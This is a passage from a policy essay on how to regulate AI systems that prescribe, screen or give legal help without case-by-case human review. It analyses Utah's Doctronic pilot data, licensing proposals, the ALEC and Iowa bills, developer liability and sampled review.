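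Patients keep their right to sue. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office noted that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The Office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either insure against AI-related claims or set aside their own funds. The new terms make it clearer whom a patient can sue, but a court would still have to decide what counts as negligence by software.

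### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when doctors were still checking every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 per cent, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. Doctors thought 31 per cent of the software's referrals were overly cautious.

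For every 100 requests, the first doctor questioned roughly six renewals, and about two of those were still in question after a second look. Another nine patients went to a doctor unnecessarily.

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) called the results "very reasonable" and quoted the 97 per cent. That figure is biased in the software's favour because the second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. The first doctor approved about 66 renewals per 100 requests. If a second doctor had reviewed those and questioned 5 per cent, about three more per 100 requests would have been in dispute.

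Second doctors also overruled the first in about two-thirds of the cases they saw. The Office told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*. That is mildly reassuring, but when doctors disagree this much, their approval is an imprecise measure of whether a renewal was right.

Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the software recommends 100 renewals and five are wrong. A doctor who catches all five and needlessly questions four others agrees with 91. If 20 are wrong and the doctor catches nine but questions no correct ones, she also agrees with 91. The first system is much safer, but both get the same score. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so an important fact it failed to collect could mislead both the software and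 the reviewers.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, so this is a weak test even if they were honest. The company needs good figures to move to a phase with less review, and a doctor who is unsure whether to object knows her employer would prefer that she didn't. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would be most informative if outside doctors saw patients' full charts and decided on each renewal before learning what the software had recommended.

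Both the 91 and the 97 per cent are below the agreement rate of more than 98 per cent that Utah requires of Legion Health. Doctronic's signed contract lists agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the state's data sheet called the software's overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but the change may also lead the software to approve more bad renewals. The contract defines its phases by number of patients and does not say that the count restarts after a software update. Doctors could therefore spend months checking one version of the software, and the checks could end after an update had changed it.

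### How much a clean record can prove

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In cases where doctors and the software disagreed, the company rated the risk as moderate at most. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

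A clean record in a few hundred cases can't rule out a fairly high rate of harm. Suppose each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm. The chance that *n* renewals in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be while leaving at least a 5 per cent chance of such a record, which means solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when *p* is small the answer is roughly 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

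| Cases without serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Serious harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2 per cent | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24 per cent | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 10 |

The true rate is probably far below 1.2 per cent, since most of these drugs are fairly safe and the patients already take them, but 250 clean cases would not establish that. Separating the drugs into groups doesn't solve this, because each group still moves on after only 250 prescriptions.

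The calculation also holds only if someone would notice the harm, which may take months to appear. And as long as doctors review every renewal, a clean record reflects both their work and the software's. To learn how the software would do alone, the state has to count the renewals that doctors stopped and judge what would have happened if those renewals had gone through. The risk ratings are a start, but they came from the company.

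A harm rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. According to the Office's memorandum, a covering clinician in ordinary practice often approves renewals from a queue, with little individual review of recent tests. If those renewals cause serious harm more often than Doctronic's, the software could be an improvement even with an imperfect record. The contract does not provide for a comparison group, so it will be hard to tell from the pilot whether the software is an improvement.

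Evidence of the benefits is also limited. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. At three months, the Office had heard favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The state could measure the benefit directly by offering the service to a random half of the eligible patients who asked for it and comparing how many in each half ran out of their tablets.

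### What the software can't see

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not her blood tests, blood-pressure readings or hospital notes. The Office acknowledges in its memorandum that these missing records matter most when treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic does.

The Office nevertheless decided against requiring access to a full medical record. It cited an estimate that 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of them. In addition, Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of some medicines, such as a 30-day supply, based on their own records. As a compromise, the Office recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and to ask those who decline both for a reason.

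That is a reasonable way to protect access, but part of the argument for it is weak. According to the memorandum, the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list included chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and certain blood thinners. Under the memorandum's own terms, the software needs a recent blood test before it renews chlorthalidone and current laboratory results before it renews those blood thinners.

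Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed several risky drugs, but they left in flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about drugs of this kind, and the state removed flecainide along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Licensed professionals thus made an AI service safer without approving each case, because one correction to the list protects every later patient even if the doctor reviewing renewals is inattentive.

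According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors when it renews a prescription, although the renewal appears in Surescripts. A family doctor who isn't told might miss a chance to reconsider the treatment. Patients may have only a limited number of refills before they must see a clinician, which reduces the risk, but that clinician may not know them.

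### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that the state had let "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill and that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. It also denied any financial interest in the outcome and described the board's role as advisory. But the board was mainly worried about renewals without individual assessment, and the doctors' reviews in April are little evidence of what will happen when those reviews stop.

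Eleven of the board's 14 members, all doctors or physician assistants, had signed the letter. Neither of the two public members had. This fits the theory that professionals see more need for professional control than their clients do, but the evidence is weak, because the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) do not record the public members' reasons, and both attended the May meeting at which the board unanimously ratified the letter. The board also voted at that meeting to meet with the AI office to review the pilots.

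Outside groups were also worried. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Public Citizen called the pilot a dangerous first step towards autonomous medical practice and said federal regulators should not ignore it. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a JAMA Health Forum article, described the pilot more favourably, as a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

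The dispute seems to have improved the programme. The board and the AI office set up a joint working group, which now comments on proposals before the state approves them. The state has also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals and several long-term models for regulation. One of those models resembles a plan to license AI systems themselves, put forward by Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues.

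Seven months after the announcement, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, in which the software prepares renewals for a doctor's approval. Its published results do not yet include any renewals that the software issued alone. The pilot's initial term ran to October 2026, and any extension requires a decision by the Office.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Legion Health's pilot covers a narrower set of drugs, mainly for depression and anxiety. The software must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These rules are sensible, but they depend on what the patient tells the software. A patient may hide suicidal thoughts from a doctor or a chatbot, but the doctor has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

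In October 2026 Utah went further and let software from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions and upload photos of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The software can choose only from approved creams and gels. It can't treat severe acne, children, or patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

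ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 500 afterwards, then check a weekly sample. The Office's rules for such pilots are stricter than Doctronic's original contract in several ways. Two independent doctors must approve each early prescription, agreement must reach at least 95 per cent, and the software may not miss any case it should have blocked or referred. A company must report a severe injury within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing everything. This rule is especially useful because it lets the state restore human review quickly if relaxing it turns out to be a mistake.

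Acne is a sensible place to start because a poor choice of cream usually causes irritation at worst. But diagnosing a new condition is harder than continuing an existing treatment. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its software's recommendations before launch, but this figure has the same weaknesses as Doctronic's. The photographs could also show something the software was not built to assess, such as a suspicious mole, which a dermatologist looking at the patient's face might notice.

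State permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time, August AI's for refills and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor therapy, but neither had begun by early October.

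### Eye screening without a specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system it allowed to produce a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A trained assistant photographs the patient's eyes with a specified camera, and the software produces a recommendation either to see an eye specialist or to return for screening in 12 months. The original authorisation covered people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

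Unlike Doctronic, the company had to measure accuracy before launch. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested the software on 900 people at ten clinics and compared its results with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images. The software found 87 per cent of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others, above the minimums of 85 and 82.5 per cent the researchers had set in advance. Abràmoff founded the company, but an independent standard leaves less room for bias than asking a company's own doctors whether they agree with its software.

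The software misses about one case in eight, and no specialist looks at the patients it clears. Using it could still be worthwhile if more people get screened. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of the referral group. Of the 25 with abnormal AI results, 16 (64 per cent) went on to see a specialist.

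A rough calculation shows that the benefit of the AI test depends on how many people would otherwise attend a specialist appointment. Suppose 100 people have the disease and the specialist never misses a case. If 22 per cent accept a referral, 22 are diagnosed. If all 100 take the AI test instead, it detects 87 cases, and if 64 per cent of those people follow up, about 56 reach a specialist, far more than 22 even though the test missed 13 cases. But if 60 per cent would have accepted the referral, the AI route does slightly worse. The trial took place among young people, who often skip these appointments, so its result may not apply to adults who already attend regularly. It also measured completed examinations, and was too small and short to show whether the AI test saved anyone's sight.

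Allowing AI eye screening without a specialist did not lead to rapid adoption. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims for it in a large database that ran to mid-2023. Even if the database missed many examinations, that is a small number for a country where more than 35 million people have diabetes. A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and get insurers to pay. Where these are the main obstacles, dropping the requirement for a licensed reviewer will not do much by itself to help patients.

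Eye-screening software can clear a patient but can't treat her, and patients with abnormal results are referred to a specialist for a full examination. Doctronic also sends difficult cases to a doctor. But when it approves a prescription renewal, the patient takes a drug on the software's recommendation, so a mistake can harm her directly.

### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, the first law firm there to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. It can send a polite reminder for as little as £2 and prepare the documents for a claim. The firm needed authorisation because English law reserves the conduct of litigation for authorised providers.

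The regulator wanted to know how the firm, Garfield, would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software may not take a step without the client's approval, and it may not suggest case law, which removes the main source of fabricated citations. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the software does, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, a solicitor who co-founded Garfield, said at the launch that he was checking all of the software's output and planned to move to checking only a sample.

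This looks like Utah's approach, except that the regulator authorised a firm that must answer for its work. The regulator could therefore approve the firm's checking process without requiring a solicitor to read every letter indefinitely. The firm's permission also has no expiry date, whereas Utah's pilots do. Simple debt claims suit this arrangement because the work is repetitive, and the client can compare the letter with the invoice before approving it.

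There seems to be no independent evaluation of how often Garfield makes mistakes or how much money its clients recover. Its authorisation shows that a regulator can authorise an AI law firm under existing rules, but not yet that clients do better. Even good results for clients would not show how the people they sue fare. A small business may now pursue an £800 debt that was not worth a solicitor's fee, while the person who receives the claim may not know that she has a defence. Researchers could compare how often defendants lose without responding in Garfield's cases and in similar cases brought by other firms.

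## What could hold AI to account instead?

If a state stops requiring a licensed person to check every case, it still needs a way to find the software's faults and compensate the people harmed by them. The most detailed proposals come from medicine, and several would license the software or the company that runs it. Others rely on lawsuits, better information for patients, or checking a sample of cases.

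### Licensing the software

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that device review fits general-purpose models badly. Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner* that this review assumes a product stays the same, has a narrow stated use and comes from one manufacturer. A general-purpose model changes often, can interpret a scan and then advise on a dose, and may run with plug-ins from other companies.

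Bressman and colleagues would license such models much as states license nurse practitioners. Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the steps. A model would first take national exams written for AI, then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as new doctors do in residency. Its licence would list the tasks it may do, for which patients and how independently. Hospitals could narrow those permissions or switch the model off. The developer would put the model through updated tests every year and report clinical results. A board could order a fix, put the model on probation or revoke its licence.

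Under this plan, liability would depend on how independently the model works. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for high-risk tasks, and the developer for lower-risk tasks that the model does largely alone. The plan would therefore still require a licensed professional for high-risk tasks but not for some of the others.

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes a similar system for software that makes decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. The software would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review a set number of its cases before it got a licence. The licence would cover defined work in one setting and be renewable every year or two. A new federal office, funded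 by developers' fees, would set standards that bind the states.

Bergman told Penn LDI that using AI to help existing doctors can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of them, so only software that works with little or no supervision adds real capacity. But in his example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors, the licensed AI might take histories and recommend next steps while a clinician still prescribed. The first licences might therefore add less capacity than his argument suggests.

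The exam would probably stop few serious applicants, since GPT-4 comfortably passed sample versions of it in 2023. It also wouldn't detect the problem Bean and colleagues found, in which models that could produce the right answer failed to convey it to ordinary users. The supervised period is a better test, but only if the supervisors notice mistakes. An annual retest is also weak because a developer may update the software many times between tests.

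There is no agreed standard for how accurate AI must be in real clinical work. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said "We don't know the answer" (quoted in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner, 2026). A sensible starting point would be how well clinicians do the same job under ordinary conditions.

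*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial published with Bressman and colleagues' article, welcomes the plan's flexibility but raises three problems. First, someone must still assess a model's particular dangers before release, so some central regulation would probably remain necessary. Second, it is unclear who would take responsibility for the model's decisions. Third, medical boards, which know how to license people, may not be able to develop the expertise to license AI.

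Bressman and colleagues partly answer the first objection by suggesting that the FDA could keep its role before release. Their liability rule helps with the second, though courts would still have to decide when a model was really under supervision. The doubt about expertise is harder to answer, especially since Allensworth found that many boards discipline people poorly.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects to treating software as a clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that he calls an AI agent "a technology product sold for profit" and notes that it can affect more people in a day than any clinician can. He wants companies' claims to be checked independently, with attention to the conditions in which the software is used. For example, software that adjusts blood-pressure medicine on a doctor's recommendation may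 deserve more trust than the same software sold to anyone.

An October 2026 AMA framework also uses the word "licensure", but a footnote limits it to permission for an AI system to work in "a defined clinical capacity". Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) contrasts this meaning with state bills that would make an AI company itself a healthcare provider.

### The ALEC and Iowa bills

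Those bills come from the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The institute is a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the data company Palantir. It argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislatures do, so bringing it inside the healthcare system is safer. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that writes model bills, has posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. That text is a draft and becomes official ALEC policy only if the group's members and board approve it.

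The act would license companies at four levels of autonomy:

- L0 is a voluntary licence for software that doesn't need one, such as a service that only provides information.
- L1 covers advice on critical or urgent conditions that people rely on in place of a clinician's judgement.
- L2 covers software that carries out a diagnosis or treatment while a licensed person supervises and can intervene.
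- L3 covers software that does so without a person supervising each case.

A company whose software renewed the sixty-year-old woman's blood-pressure tablets would need an L2 licence if a doctor could step in and an L3 licence if not. Either licence would let the software prescribe any drug in its approved scope except controlled substances. A general chatbot that advised her about her tablets would need no licence, because the act exempts advice on chronic, non-critical conditions. Like Illinois's therapy act, this act would put most of its demands on the specialised service.

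A company would start with a two-year provisional licence. To get a full one, its software would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician. The company would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a doctor as medical director, and it would owe patients a duty of loyalty. If the regulator missed its deadline, usually 90 days, the company would automatically get a temporary licence once it swore that it met the requirements.

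The regulator could limit a new company to certain counties or a maximum number of patients. But those limits would not apply to consenting patients whose doctor confirmed that they lived in an area short of clinicians, had several chronic conditions, or couldn't see a clinician soon enough. Tens of millions of Americans meet at least one of these criteria. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* (2026), based on the same model, goes further and, for these patients, would override every restriction on a new licence, including a requirement that doctors review the software's early cases.

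Both texts require companies to keep a copy of each version of their software, so that an investigator can reconstruct what went wrong. ALEC's text exempts components the company can't access, such as another firm's large language model, which may be the part that caused the mistake. Iowa's text has no such exemption, but it lets a company delete a version two years after first using it, unless an investigation has begun. A patient who discovers an injury later may find that the company has already deleted the evidence.

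Neither bill is law anywhere. Iowa legislators introduced their version on 18 March 2026 and advanced it a week later, according to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026). According to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), the only speaker in favour was a lobbyist for the Cicero Institute, and a lobbyist for independent physicians asked for a trained human to act as a "safety check". The Iowa bill did not pass, and neither did a version in Idaho. In September, the institute published a revised model bill in time for the 2027 legislative sessions.

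Utah is considering a more cautious law. A draft that its AI office published on 24 November 2026 would let software act before a clinician's review only under a temporary contract like Doctronic's, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft's definition of "meaningful review", a licensed person must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and must be able to reject it. Checking a sample does not count, nor does review by a clinician with too little time or information to judge the case. This would rule out many cursory approvals that a bare requirement to "approve" allows, though the draft as described would not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

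### Regulating the company that provides the service

A state can also regulate every organisation that uses AI to serve patients or clients, without deciding whether to license a particular model. England did something like this when it authorised Garfield as a law firm. The proposal that CLEAR summarises would put the duties on companies that develop and deploy professional AI.

Utah's draft would hold AI to account through hospitals' existing licences. A hospital would have to record which version of each AI tool it runs, which patients the tool is used on, who may act on the output and who answers for a failure. The hospital could not make using the tool a condition of employment, so a doctor who distrusted it could decline.

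The hospital would pay for this work and probably pass the cost on to patients and insurers, but it could reveal faults that no individual reviewer would see. Hospitals need information from vendors to do this work. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how they perform, so Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information themselves.

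This kind of regulation fails if the hospital fills in the forms and nobody checks the software against patients' results. It also does not cover companies without a licence. If a tenant uses a chatbot that no law firm or hospital runs, a state would have to create a new duty for its developer.

### Making developers pay

The law can hold those companies liable without a new licensing system. Under current American law, a manufacturer that properly warns a doctor about a product's risks usually doesn't have to warn the patient. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on AI misdiagnosis, argues that this doctrine concentrates liability on clinicians while protecting developers from claims over faults that clinicians can hardly detect. It proposes that a developer's liability should rise as meaningful human review falls. A company therefore couldn't escape liability by paying clinicians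 to sign off without meaningful review.

For software that acts before a clinician's review, Utah's draft would treat anyone who controls the system as a healthcare provider whom patients can sue for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the software. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any of them, so two companies couldn't defeat her case by blaming each other. The rule might cover a hospital that only adjusted the settings, which could discourage hospitals from adopting good software.

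Compulsory insurance could help pay these claims, and insurers can charge more for software that has not passed a proper test. But insurers have little claims history for autonomous AI. One bad update could also injure hundreds of people at once, which is much harder to insure than the separate mistakes of hundreds of doctors.

The required amount of cover therefore matters. Suppose a company renews a million prescriptions a year, and one in 20,000 causes $200,000 of harm. That is 50 injuries and $10 million in losses, or $10 a renewal. ALEC's text gives the example of cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, which would pay 15 of the 50 patients in full, although it also includes a provision that cover should reflect the number of patients. Iowa's bill requires only cover equivalent to a human specialist's, although the software might treat hundreds of times as many people.

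If only 3 per cent of injured patients claimed, as in Utah and Colorado, the expected cost would fall from $10 to 30 cents a renewal. Liability therefore works much better if patients find out that the software injured them, for example through a duty to report harm.

While a company's licence is provisional, ALEC's act would also cap damages for non-economic harm, such as pain, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. Regulators know least about the software during this period, so patients would bear more of the risk when it is hardest to judge. Federal and state lawmakers are increasingly interested in AI liability, but none of their proposals had passed by mid-2026, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026).

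### Certificates and protected titles

Friedman proposed certification as an alternative to licensing. For AI, a certificate might state that a tool for eviction cases found the available defence in 95 per cent of test files. A tenant who couldn't afford a certified tool could still use an uncertified one.

No one needs ALEC's L0 licence to operate, but a company may want it to bill insurers separately. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes other proposals that would use independent verification organisations to assess AI models.

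If the developer pays for the certificate, it may choose the most lenient certifier, much as banks shopped around for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A public body could prevent this by assigning the certifier. Certification should also test the AI with members of the public, not just on exam questions.

Even an accurate certificate helps only people who pay attention to it. Customers in Farronato and colleagues' study paid more attention to reviews than to verified licences. Someone with a sudden headache at midnight will probably ask whichever chatbot is already on their phone. Certification also does not protect third parties, so it suits advice about a lease better than prescribing antibiotics, where overuse breeds resistance that can harm other people.

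Protecting professional titles, as California's AB 489 does, is even less burdensome. It corrects the false belief that a chatbot is a licensed professional, but it doesn't show whether the advice is good or help someone who gets bad advice from an honestly labelled chatbot.

### What a sample can find

Suppose software renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and gets 1 per cent of them, or 1,000, wrong. Doctors who review a random 10 per cent of the renewals will see about 100 of the errors. If they catch 40 per cent of the errors they see, they will find about 40, compared with about 400 if they reviewed every renewal. At $12.50 a review, sampling costs an average of $1.25 per renewal, while reviewing everything costs $12.50.

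The other 960 errors go uncorrected, and some of the 40 will already have done harm. Sampling is much better for measuring common errors. If doctors caught every error in the sample, they could estimate the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if they caught only 40 per cent, they would report an error rate of 0.4 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. The regulator can correct for this only if it knows what share of errors the doctors catch, which it could measure by planting errors in the sample.

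Checking a sample would also reveal a faulty update fairly quickly. If the error rate tripled to 3 per cent, the same doctors would find about ten errors a month instead of three. They would learn more for the same money if they checked a larger share of the risky cases, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did, and kept a small random sample to catch faults in the risk score.

Rare harms are a different matter. Suppose one renewal in 20,000 causes serious harm, or five a year. The chance that a 10 per cent sample misses all *h* of the harmful renewals is

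0.9*ʰ*,

which is 59 per cent when *h* is 5. Even if the number of harms doubled to ten, the sample would miss all of them 35 per cent of the time. And a doctor who does review one of these renewals sees a record of the decision, and may have no way of knowing that the patient collapsed three weeks later.

To find such harms, regulators need a lot of data on what happened to patients afterwards. Suppose the state links all 100,000 renewals to hospital records, and 100 of these patients would have gone to hospital with similar problems anyway. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about ten, the square root of 100, so five extra admissions would not stand out. If states pooled data on 10 million renewals, they would expect 10,000 ordinary admissions, give or take about 100, and the 500 extra ones would stand out. They would also need data on similar patients who didn't use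 the software, to know how many admissions to expect.

Until there is that much data, individual reports can reveal some faults. A single report that software renewed a drug despite a recorded allergy is enough to justify an investigation. Iowa's bill lets companies include such events in an annual performance report, so the regulator might not learn of a January death until many months later. Utah's 24-hour deadline for reporting severe injuries in its first-prescription pilots is far better.

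A company can report only what it knows. A patient who collapses goes to a hospital, which may not know that software renewed her prescription. A reporting duty should therefore cover hospitals and pharmacies too, and prescriptions should identify the software. Courts already record some legal outcomes, so a regulator could compare how often tenants who used an AI service lost by default with the rate for similar tenants who did not, without having lawyers review any files.

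### Who can afford a licence

Licensing software would not end the risk of capture, because large AI companies can spread the cost of compliance over more cases. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to test a medical AI system and comply with its licence. That adds $2 a case for a company with a million cases a year and $200 a case for one with 10,000, so a small company with better software might never get to sell it. Both ALEC's act and Bergman and colleagues' plan would fund the regulator through fees on developers, which would add to this problem unless the fees rose with the number of patients.

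ALEC's act is meant to prevent capture by doctors. Any rule that materially restricts licensed AI companies would need written evidence of a risk to patients and a two-thirds vote of a nine-member board appointed by the governor. Four of the nine seats go to people with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology or ethics, and the text doesn't bar them from working for AI companies. Since a restriction needs six votes, those four could block it by themselves. Iowa's board would have 11 members, but four similar members could still block a restriction. A rule that loosened the requirements would not need the two-thirds vote.

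A state would also have to license most companies that already held an unrestricted licence for a similar service in another state, unless it found that state's rules materially less protective. Companies would have a reason to apply first in the most lenient state. A legislature could reduce these risks by keeping people with a financial interest off the board, publishing test results, and paying for the tests so that small companies could take them.

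The table compares the options for a service with a million cases a year. The costs are illustrative and assume, as above, $12.50 for a five-minute review and $2 million a year for testing and compliance.

| Option | Cost per case | How soon it detects faults | Remedy for the injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | $12.50 | At once, if the reviewer notices; slowly for patterns across patients | Malpractice claim against the reviewer |
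| Licence for the AI system | About $2, plus early supervision | Before launch if the tests cover the fault; otherwise through complaints or yearly retests | Claim against the clinician and hospital, or against the developer if the AI works alone |
| ALEC and Iowa bills | About $2, plus insurance | Often only in a yearly report | Claim against the company, with some damages capped at first |
| Regulation of the company | Depends on how much checking the company must do | Within weeks if the company tracks results; otherwise at the next audit | None, unless the law adds a right to sue |
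| Developer liability with insurance | 30 cents to $10, depending on how many people claim | Months or years after the injury | Damages, up to what the insurance and the company can pay |
| Certification and protected titles | Up to $2 for a certified service; almost nothing for a title rule | At the initial test or renewal | Usually none for bad advice; possibly a claim over a false title or certificate |
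| Sampled review with a duty to report harm | $1.25, plus reporting | Weeks for common errors; for rare harms, as soon as someone reports them or enough data builds up | None by itself, though a report may give the person evidence for a claim |
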